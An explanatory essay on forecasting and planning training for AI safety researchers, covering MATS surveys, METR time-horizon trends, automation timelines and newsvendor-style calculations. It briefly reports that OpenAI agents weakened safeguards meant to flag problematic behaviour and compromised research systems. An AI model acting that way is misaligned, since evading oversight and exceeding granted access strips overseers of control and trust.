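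Employers also told MATS Research that three months was often too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or only under close supervision. A fellowship could therefore train the kind of person employers wanted without employers being able to tell. Some suggested longer evaluations, while others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

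According to Żurek, respondents to a 2023 survey often named information security experts as a group that AI safety particularly needed. Job postings have since confirmed the demand, especially at AI companies, but three years after the survey, very few programs train people for this work.

### Organisations that do not exist yet

Surveys can only cover organisations that already exist. One reader of MATS's 2024 report compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In a small organisation, the founder usually fills that role before anyone can interview the organisation, and current hiring plans don't include the jobs that future founders will create. MATS deliberately said little about founders in the 2024 report.

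Surveys of existing employers could miss a large share of future jobs, because some will be at organisations that haven't been founded yet. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. Suppose ten of a fellowship's 100 graduates start five organisations, and each organisation hires ten people. That creates 50 jobs in addition to the founders' own. A survey that found 100 planned hires at existing employers before the fellowship began would have missed a third of all the hiring. Some of the new organisations would close, though, so the lasting effect would be smaller. Żurek guesses that people found at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few have much impact.

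Existing employers also base their answers on the research they are doing now. An interpretability lead surveyed in early 2024 would probably have asked for people to help reverse-engineer networks. That answer would have been honest and accurate, but out of date at Google DeepMind by the end of 2025. Interviewers could partly correct for this by asking whom the team would hire if its current agenda failed.

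Talking to funders helps too, because they read proposals from people who have not started yet. MATS included funders in both rounds of interviews. In 2024, funders of independent researchers said they preferred proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new agendas, which suggested little demand for new Connectors.

But funders partly create the demand they describe. Żurek estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. If it expects few jobs for people with new agendas and therefore funds few such people, its forecast will come true whether or not the agendas were any good. Interviewing more small funders would broaden the sample, but it wouldn't change where most of the money comes from.

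### Forecasts that nobody has scored

When MATS Research published the late 2025 interviews, a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up. The reader found the new report convincing but worried that people might train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appeared. MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed the earlier report. It thought the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting, and that past predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change!" It suggested checking again in two years.

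That answer is candid, but it overstates how good a forecast the earlier report was. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, so they offered no shared forecast that could turn out to be correct. Their account of their needs at the time did hold up.

For a 2026 review, Żurek collected everything she could find from roughly the previous three years on hiring and training in AI safety. She wrote that one of the things people should publish but haven't is forecasts of how hiring needs might change, such as how AI's growing ability to attack computer systems might affect demand for security experts. She also warned that most of her evidence came from a few sources, mainly MATS and, for grantmaking jobs, Coefficient Giving. If MATS has a mistaken picture of the field, many of the documents that seem to confirm that picture may repeat the mistake.

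Employers could make their expectations possible to score by attaching a probability and a date. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an employer gives an 80% chance that at least a quarter of its technical hires in 2027 will be Connectors. If that happens, the score is 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so an employer whose average score over many predictions is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

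Even several predictions from each of 23 employers would provide less evidence than their number suggests. The employers read the same research and use the same AI models, so an unexpected advance or setback would make most of them wrong together. The results would still show whether they had done better than a simple rule such as "next year's hires will be the same mix as this year's". American government forecasters beat that kind of rule by only a small margin for detailed occupations.

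The prediction about Connectors is too vague for this kind of test. "More valuable" could mean that employers will hire more Connectors, pay them more or think more highly of them. If Connectors went from 2% of technical hires to 4%, the prediction would be right, but a program that had given half its places to Connectors would have trained far too many. The published report also has no count of Connectors hired in 2025, so anyone checking the prediction in late 2027 will first have to work out that number.

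## Whether AI changes the work faster than people can be trained

Employers expect Connectors to become more valuable because they think AI agents will learn to run experiments before learning to choose them. Every skills forecast includes a guess about which tasks people will still do. For example, a planner who predicts that the field will need 200 more Iterators in 2029 assumes that agents won't be running most of the field's experiments by then.

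### What agents can do now

OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. It published new estimates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how many tasks the agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
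|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks count as engineering, so a forecast of how many engineers the field needs would miss this difference.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and understate it if researchers grew more confident and handed over harder tasks of the same length. Agents also still needed a lot of help in the first half of the year. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside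 OpenAI* (2026).

METR tests models on tasks that it has also timed people doing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes for each. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, whose answers can be checked.

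*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a small trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole company and concludes, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It also concludes that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

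### Doublings during training

In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months, which the table also uses. At that rate, the number of doublings during a person's training depends heavily on the route they take.

| Route | Time | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship alone | 3 months | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| MATS, from the opening of applications | 8 months | 2.2 | 1.1 |
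| MATS with the extension | 14 to 20 months | 3.9 to 5.6 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Five-year doctorate | 60 months | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Median US doctorate in computing | 68 months | 19.0 | 9.8 |

The trend is still of some use to an applicant to MATS. If the horizon is 27 hours when applications open, it will be about 126 hours, or three working weeks, when the program ends. The same calculation for the median doctorate gives a horizon of about 7,000 years of work for one person. METR could not time anyone on such a task, so the trend will stop or lose its meaning long before the student graduates.

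The choice of doubling time also matters far more over the length of a doctorate. The faster rate gives a horizon about twice as long as the slower rate after eight months, and about 600 times as long after 5.7 years. This is another case of the paradox of manpower planning, but here the growth rate itself has roughly doubled in less than two years.

### Why a doubling is not a change in skill demand

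Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. So a doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean that employers need half as many researchers, or researchers with twice as much judgement. Going from four-hour to eight-hour tasks may not change hiring at all if somebody still has to check every result, while a much smaller improvement could eliminate a job if it makes the checking unnecessary.

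Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

If that 33-fold gap stayed the same, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months, because 33 times is about five doublings at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months. That is longer than most fellowships but much shorter than a doctorate. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. In that case, the horizon for real research doubles more slowly than every 3.6 months, but nobody can yet say how much more slowly.

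Demand also depends on what employers do with the time they save. Suppose a research project takes 24 hours of coding and running experiments and 16 hours of choosing experiments and checking the results. If agents take over three quarters of the coding and running, people spend 6 hours on it and the project takes 22 hours instead of 40.

| | Before agents | With agents, same number of projects | With agents, twice as many projects |
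|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per project | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Share spent on choosing and checking | 40% | 73% | 73% |
| People needed | 100 | 55 | 110 |

The same agents could therefore cut the number of jobs by 45% or increase it by 10%. OpenAI's researchers do seem to be running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

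Events can also shift demand in ways that even a perfect forecast of the agents' success rates could miss. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

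### How good AI is at research judgement

Most of these figures measure coding and other tasks with clear results, but METR has also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tests resemble alignment work, since empirical researchers design evaluations and theoretical researchers spend much of their time judging arguments.

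One likely reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

A score of zero useful designs doesn't show how close the models came, because a design that is almost good enough gets the same score as a hopeless one. Researchers also reject many of each other's ideas, so scoring human designs on the same test would make the result easier to interpret. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

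OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. This is only weak evidence that agents plan badly. OpenAI measured output in tokens (small pieces of text), and deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing code for a new one. Researchers may also prefer to make these decisions themselves.

Well-defined problems may need less human judgement, since human ideas did not help the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested. But someone still had to notice those problems and decide how to measure them, and the test did not cover that work.

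### Three predictions about human judgement

Some people expect judgement, agenda-setting and checking to become more valuable as agents do more of the other work. OpenAI argues that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit how fast research can go. In the example above, choosing and checking rose from 40% of the work to 73%. Alignment teams have a particular reason to want people who can check what agents do, because OpenAI reported in October that two of its agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

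Even so, employers may not hire more people for their judgement. If 100 researchers each spend 73% of their time exercising judgement, they may already provide all that their employer needs. A beginner would gain only if the employer wanted more projects than those 100 people could direct.

Others expect AI to take over judgement soon after execution. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to. He thinks the doubling in speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but that a shortage could still slow it later.

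Todd's extrapolation assumes that judgement will follow the same trend as the work agents do now, and METR's tests give some reason to doubt that. But people who doubted rapid progress have recently been wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR's investigators did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a third prediction, that AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what models can do. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

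This argument is weakest inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used agents 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, so adoption was fast. Even there, people can slow the change. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and teams had to rework their methods to fit new restrictions.

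Universities and government institutes will probably change more slowly, because they have to get budgets, security approvals and new job descriptions before they can reorganise the work. A fellow who wants to join one of them may therefore be able to rely on present demand as a guide for longer than one who wants to join OpenAI. However, someone trained for slower employers may not suit the AI companies.

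### How timelines change a skills forecast

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system could also do safety and alignment research, and would work under human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, the field would still need supervisors, but the goal doesn't imply how many.

Expert panels give much later dates for a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median date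 of 2047.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. AI could automate alignment research while still being worse than a good lawyer or accountant, and that would not meet the panel's milestone. No expert on the panel treated 2050 as the date when alignment skills lose their value, and a program that did so would be mistaken.

Forecasters also use other milestones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents. This result suggests that OpenAI is much of the way to that milestone but has not reached it, though the survey question was hypothetical and covered whole research teams.

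The panel may also have underestimated near-term progress. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported a year earlier. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. One early result doesn't show that the 2050 date is wrong, but the panel answered before most of this year's evidence on research automation came out.

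The disagreement affects long training much more than short training. Suppose someone starts in January 2027 and their skills keep their value until AI automates the work:

| When AI automates the work | Years of use after a fellowship that ends in April 2027 | Years of use after a median doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | About 1 | 0 |
| Mid-2039 | About 12 | About 7 |
| Mid-2050 | About 23 | About 18 |

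The fellowship is short enough to be of some use even if OpenAI's date is right. The doctorate looks worthwhile if the date is 2050 but not if it is 2028. The table somewhat understates the value of doctorates, since doctoral students do research while they train and may publish something important in their second year.

Asking more experts won't settle the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a program knew which expert to trust, that expert would still give it a wide range of dates.

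### If agents do the junior work

Junior researchers have usually learned by doing the simpler parts of somebody else's project. They write the code, run the experiments, see what goes wrong and gradually make more of the decisions themselves. In September, OpenAI completed a system it calls an "automated research intern". The term means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it also fairly describes an Iterator in their first job.

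Agents may also replace some informal teaching. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers are presumably solving more problems with agents, which saves everyone time. A newcomer might learn less this way than from an engineer who explains why a system failed, but we can't tell from attendance alone.

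Becker's theory of training explains why employers may stop hiring beginners even if they will need senior people later. Suppose a junior researcher does $120,000 of work a year and takes up $40,000 of a supervisor's time. The employer can afford to pay the junior $80,000. If AI agents can do the same work for $30,000, the junior's work is worth only $30,000 to the employer, who would lose $10,000 a year even if the junior worked for free. The employer might accept that loss to gain a senior researcher in five years, but another employer could hire that person away, so each employer has a reason to let the others do the training.

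The damage from hiring fewer juniors would take years to appear. For example, a field with 400 senior researchers that loses 10% of them a year has to replace 40 annually. If one junior in five becomes senior after five years, the field has to hire 200 juniors a year. If employers halved that number in 2027, they wouldn't notice a problem until 2032, when only 20 new seniors would arrive. Even if they quickly hired more juniors, those juniors would take another five years to become senior.

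If AI takes over judgement by 2028, the field won't need the senior researchers it failed to train, but it will need them badly if the slower forecasts are right and human judgement stays valuable. A program that cuts junior training because it expects fast automation is therefore taking a large risk by relying on one timeline.

Funders could pay for junior work as training, whether or not anybody needs the results. Many fellowships already do something like this. It removes the cost to employers, but supervisors would still be scarce, and they would have to spend time on work that agents could do faster.

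Beginners could also use agents to start making research decisions earlier. A three-month fellowship has about 60 working days. If an experiment takes ten days by hand and three with agents, a fellow could see the results of 20 experiments instead of 6 and get much more practice at guessing which will work. That could make research taste quicker to learn, provided the fellow makes the choices and doesn't just approve the agent's suggestions.

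The main objection is that people who have never done the work may not notice when an agent does it badly. Fellows could do a few experiments by hand first, or repeat some of an agent's work to look for mistakes. If repeating an experiment takes the full ten days, a fellow who repeated two would have 40 days left, enough for 13 experiments with agents. The fellow would still see more than twice as many results as someone who worked entirely by hand.

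Employers can also recruit senior people from other fields, as the Anthropic Residency does. Other employers and universities have already paid for these people's experience. But if agents take over junior work in physics and software engineering too, those fields will eventually have fewer senior people to recruit.

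## How programs can choose what to teach when needs are uncertain

Training programs must choose mentors, topics and applicants several times a year, even though forecasters disagree about automation. They usually do so without a published forecast, and their project lists show their choices.

### What the fellowships offer now

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. Garg describes a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu". By offering it, the field bets that its topic is a good one for training the next researchers.

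SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, two Berkeley researchers planned to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity and stop the model before it acted. Another compared the screening of DNA orders with regulation in similar areas.

A count of themes is hard to convert into a count of trainees. SPAR tagged the Berkeley project with three themes (alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability), so it would add one to each theme's total whether it took one person or several. A theme can also stay the same while the work changes. Nanda and colleagues stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to practical safety problems, but "interpretability" describes both. Anyone using these lists to track demand for skills should therefore also record the methods each project needs.

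Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and guesses that several hundred more a year finish the 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance. Many of the research programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Organisers who do both must think that a weak fellow is worse than an empty place.

Programs may be too strict about whom they admit. Żurek points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have very little time for each. Some of the people programs reject would probably have done as well as some they accept.

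*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* reports that almost all entry programs prepare people for research, despite broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety. Programs rely on researchers as mentors, which probably explains part of this focus on research.

### How mentors shape what people learn

MATS builds each stream around its mentors' work, so choosing mentors largely determines what fellows will learn. According to MATS, a cohort has more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors, or about two fellows per mentor. Even if a perfect forecast showed that the field would need 20 people who can secure AI data centres, a fellowship could not train any of them until it found someone who knew the subject and had time to supervise.

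One mentor can influence what many fellows learn. MATS says that Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 of its fellows, more than half the size of a cohort. When he changed his mind about interpretability, he also changed what his future fellows would learn, without planners having to forecast which skills the field would need. His stream now covers problems such as detecting deception and finding out why a model did something worrying.

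MATS evidently has plenty of willing mentors to choose from. According to a MATS reply in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It may lack mentors who meet its standard, or the money and office space to take more of them. A shortage of supervisors is clearer among employers, where hiring managers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers.

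MATS can most easily act on a view of future needs when it selects mentors. It uses a measure of research diversity to choose them, and thinks this is one reason the number of strong Connectors has generally grown, even though they now make up a smaller share of each cohort. After the winter 2023–24 program, well before the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and set up an advisory board on mentors. The timing doesn't show that MATS foresaw those changes, but when a program balances its topics, fewer fellows are affected if one topic changes.

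Programs can also make better use of the mentors they have. In the same winter program, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done thanks to MATS's research managers. If 50 mentors used all of that gain to mentor fellows, MATS could take about ten more. This is probably optimistic, because mentors estimated the gain themselves and may prefer to use it for their own research.

In its 2024 report on talent needs, MATS said that people usually take years to develop the skills to contribute, while its research phase lasted ten weeks. It found it more reliable to admit people who already had about 90% of the ability they needed than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

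A fellowship can respond to a forecast by changing its admissions test as well as its teaching. For example, MATS planned to check the software engineering skills of more applicants in advance, and a program can make that kind of change in one cohort. But selection can only supply skills that people have already learned elsewhere. If nobody has the skill yet, the program has to develop it, which takes longer and uses more of the mentors' time.

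### Treating training as a supply problem

Companies have long had similar trouble deciding which managers to train. In *Talent management for the twenty-first century*, Cappelli (2008) proposed that they plan for uncertain staffing needs much as supply chain managers plan for uncertain demand. A shop that can't predict how many coats it will sell can still decide how many to stock, order them in small batches, and keep some in a warehouse that supplies several branches.

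He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies rarely know what they will be building in five years or which skills they will need to build it. According to *HRO Today*'s "The Human Supply Chain", he objects to preparing one person for one future job because, by the time the person is ready, the job may have changed or disappeared, or the person may have left.

According to Business Digest's *Talent on Demand Summary* (2008), most companies either trained their own people, as companies had done since the 1950s, or hired from outside, as became common in the 1970s. Training avoids the cost of recruiting and settling in new people, while hiring can be faster. But a company that starts looking only when it is already short of people still has to wait, and outsiders may lack the particular skills it needs, as the Singapore Civil Service College's review *Talent on Demand* points out.

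Cappelli recommends that companies train fewer people than they expect to need and hire others to cover any shortfall, according to *Operations Principles Applied to Talent Management* (2008), a summary of his article. He also recommends spending training money on the posts that are hardest to fill from outside.

For alignment research, Cappelli's advice would mean hiring most managers and software engineers from other industries and spending more of the training money on Connectors. But Connectors are so hard to train that a program could do this and still end up with few of them.

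His advice also works differently for a company and for a whole field. If Anthropic hires a senior researcher from Redwood Research, the field has the same number of senior researchers as before. The field gains only if a hire comes from outside alignment research or can do more useful work in the new job.

Cappelli also suggests dividing training into shorter units (*Apply Operations Principles to Talent Management*). Suppose a company needs three years to train someone for a department. If it teaches general skills for the first year and chooses the department afterwards, it has to forecast the department's needs two years ahead instead of three.

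MATS already works in stages. It offers its extension only to fellows who have shown strong research potential in the main program, so it can see their work before committing to the longer and more expensive part. This can leave fellows unsure in March whether they will have a place to work in May.

A third option is to pool people so that one group can fill posts in several departments. The savings depend on how many spare people each approach requires.

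### How many people to train

If a program has a forecast and a reasonable idea of its likely error, it can work out how many people to train. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose the program is deciding whether to add one more place. If demand turns out to be lower than the number of people it has trained, the extra person has no suitable job. If demand is higher, the extra person fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The program should keep adding places until the expected costs balance:

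chance of a surplus × cost of one surplus person = chance of a shortage × cost of one missing person

The two chances add up to 1, so the best number to train is the one that satisfies:

probability that this number covers demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If being one researcher short does three times as much harm as having one too many, the right-hand side is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, so the program should train enough people to meet demand three times out of four. If demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the number to train is 0.67 standard deviations above average demand. The standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread, and about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

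With an average demand of 100 posts, the rule gives:

| Cost of a missing person | Train, if the standard deviation is 20 | Train, if the standard deviation is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the cost of a surplus person | 113 | 140 |
| The same | 100 | 100 |
| One third of it | 87 | 60 |

More uncertainty therefore makes the number of people to train depend more on how harmful a shortage would be compared with a surplus, but it isn't in itself a reason to train more people or fewer. Planners who disagree completely about that comparison would choose numbers between 87 and 113 if the standard deviation is 20, and between 60 and 140 if it is 60.

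The table also shows that Cappelli is right to recommend training too few people when a company can quickly hire good replacements. Being a person short then does little harm, so the company should train fewer people than the average forecast.

A program can estimate the standard deviation from its past forecast errors, because for a normal distribution it is about 1.25 times the average error. A standard deviation of 20 corresponds to an average error of 16%, and one of 60 to 48%. The 48% figure is close to the 45% error in the American forecasts for detailed occupations in 2000, so a standard deviation of 60 isn't absurd for a small alignment specialty. However, the normal distribution is a rough fit when errors are that large, because it gives a 5% chance that employers will want fewer than zero people.

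Following the rule reduces losses, but a better forecast would reduce them much more, if anyone could produce one. Suppose each surplus person counts as a loss of one unit and each missing person as a loss of three. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 60, a program that trains 100 people would lose 96 units on average, while one that follows the rule and trains 140 would lose 76, about a fifth less. A forecast good enough to cut the standard deviation to 20 would reduce the loss to 25.

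The rule gives the total number of people to train across everyone who trains for the same jobs, so alignment programs that don't know one another's plans could each follow it and together train far too many people.

The rule also assumes that the program can train as many people as it likes. Suppose the demand forecast has a standard deviation of 20, and the program should train 113 people but has mentors for only 80. There is an 84% chance that demand will be higher than 80, so one more place would save an average of 2.4 units (0.84 × 3 − 0.16 × 1). In that case the program should spend its next dollar on finding mentors, because a more precise forecast would only improve its estimate of the shortfall.

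### Spare specialists and spare generalists

Suppose the field has four research topics, each of which will need 25 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Being one person short is still three times as bad as having one too many.

If each person can work on only one topic, the rule calls for about 7 spare people in each, or 27 in total once the fractions are added. If everyone can work on all four topics, only the total matters. When the demands are independent, their variances add up, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

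standard deviation of the total = √(4 × 10²) = 20

The program then needs only about 13 spare people, because generalists can move from a topic that needs fewer people than expected to one that needs more. It can train 113 generalists instead of 127 specialists, and the average loss from surpluses and shortages falls from 51 units to 25.

Spreading trainees across topics doesn't have the same effect, because the effect depends on people being able to move between topics. A program that trains 25 people in each of the four topics is unlikely to be wrong about all of them, but an interpretability specialist still can't fill an empty post in another topic.

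The saving also depends on how the four demands are related:

| How demand changes | Standard deviation of the total | Spare generalists | Spare specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics trade places and the total stays fixed | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Topics change independently | 20 | 13 | 27 |
| Topics partly rise and fall together (correlation of 0.5) | 32 | 21 | 27 |
| Topics rise and fall exactly together | 40 | 27 | 27 |

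People who can switch topics protect the field well when researchers move from one agenda to another, but not when a large funder cuts funding for every topic, because there are then no vacancies for them to move into. Non-profits in particular should expect some of their demand for staff to rise and fall together, because so many of them depend on Coefficient Giving.

Generalists may also be less productive. If each does 89% as much work as a specialist, the program has to train 127 of them, the same as the number of specialists. Because generalists would go where employers needed them, the field would still be short of only about 3 people's work on average, instead of 6. Any further loss of productivity, or a longer and more expensive course, could easily eliminate this advantage.

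A program that teaches each person two of the four topics, in fixed pairs, needs about 19 spare people. This achieves more than half of the reduction in spare people that would come from teaching everyone all four, which is presumably much harder than teaching each person a second topic.

The program could also train specialists for the more certain part of demand and keep everyone else flexible. In this example, each topic has an 84% chance of needing at least 15 people, so the program could safely train 15 specialists in each. In alignment research, the specialists might build secure test environments that several employers have already agreed to fund. The others could learn to design experiments and work with models' internal activity, and choose a topic later.

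### A fellowship, a doctoral scholarship and a senior hire

Fellowships have the easiest version of the problem because their organisers only have to forecast about eight months ahead when applications open, and some can change topics often. MATS, for example, can do so with each of its three cohorts a year. Suppose a fellowship expects 100 jobs, with a standard deviation of 20. If being one researcher short is three times as bad as having one too many, it should aim for 113 fellows.

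A short fellowship can reasonably teach fairly specialised skills, because most of what fellows learn will still be current when they finish, and someone who has to change topic has lost only a few months. The main danger is that the next cohort learns the same skills because the same mentors are available, even though employers have already filled the posts that needed those skills.

Funding a doctorate requires forecasting further ahead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications. One will study the circuits inside AI agents that let them coordinate covertly, and another will test ways to oversee groups of agents. A student who started a doctorate this year and took the median time would finish in 2032, by which time agents may work quite differently.

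Suppose a funder expects 100 posts in that year, with a standard deviation of 60. If the doctorate is narrow, a surplus graduate might be three times as bad as an empty post, because the graduate has spent almost six years on the training. The rule then gives 60 places. If students can change topic, and their skills are useful enough elsewhere to make the two outcomes equally bad, the rule gives 100. So a funder can justify more doctorates by making them more flexible, even if its forecast of jobs doesn't improve.

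The funder can also let students specialise later. If they choose their topic after three years, the funder has to forecast 2.7 years ahead instead of 5.7. If forecast errors grow roughly with the square root of time, as they often do, the standard deviation falls from 60 to 41. With the narrow doctorate's costs, the rule then allows 72 specialists instead of 60. But students who spend three years on general preparation have less time to become experts, whom alignment research also needs.

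Programs can also pick topics that should last. MATS has a theory track for people with deep mathematical training, which covers subjects such as agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and decisions) and formal models of trust. MATS describes these as problems that will still matter when AI systems are far more capable. That is also a forecast, and it could be wrong, as MIRI was about how long its own theoretical work would last. But a topic chosen to last suits a doctorate better than one that depends on the weaknesses of this year's models.

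For a single senior hire, the bell curve isn't much use. The employer needs the person or it doesn't, so the rule becomes:

hire if the probability of needing the person > surplus cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose a senior researcher costs $400,000 for a year, and an employer that needs one but has none loses $1.2 million because its junior staff have no supervisor. The employer should hire if the chance of needing the researcher is above 25%. A six-month placement for $200,000 that provided the same protection would lower that threshold to about 14%. This is the simplest form of Cappelli's argument for short stages, though a six-month visitor would probably supervise people less well.

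Employers can combine hiring with training. Larkin lists M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals who want to move into AI. The fellows already know security, which takes years to learn, so the program can concentrate on what is different about AI. This looks like a sensible response to the many security jobs that AI companies advertise.

Experienced people can find it hard to move into AI safety from other fields. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations. They called the move the most complicated career change they had made. People who agreed to talk about it may not be typical, but some employers could be overestimating how quickly they can fill a shortage from outside the field.

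### What a surplus costs the trainees

Calling extra trainees a "surplus" can obscure the losses they bear. A program that trains 140 people for 100 jobs has met every employer's needs, and the people who run it may consider that a success. But the 40 people who don't get one of those jobs have given up earnings, often moved to another city, and may have turned down other work.

For MATS's winter 2027 program, MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and provides computing worth up to $16,000 a month for technical research. Over 12 weeks this comes to about $17,000 and up to $43,000, besides housing, meals and travel. Suppose a similar fellowship spends $60,000 on each person, who also gives up $30,000 of earnings beyond the stipend, and that a missing researcher costs the field $135,000. With an average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 60, the answer depends on what the organisers count:

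| What the organisers count | Cost of one surplus person | Number to train |
|---|---|---|
| Their own spending | $60,000 | 130 |
| Their own spending and the trainee's lost earnings | $90,000 | 115 |
| Both, minus $45,000 for the value of the skills elsewhere | $45,000 | 140 |

If the organisers ignore the trainees' losses, they train 15 people too many. If the extra trainees can use their skills in other jobs, the organisers should train more people.

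Supporters of rapid expansion can reasonably argue that the last row is the realistic one. People who have run machine learning experiments or written a paper can usually find other work, and Becker's theory implies that they can take such general skills to many employers. Some may return to alignment research when funding grows, which would give the field a reserve of trained people it doesn't have to pay for.

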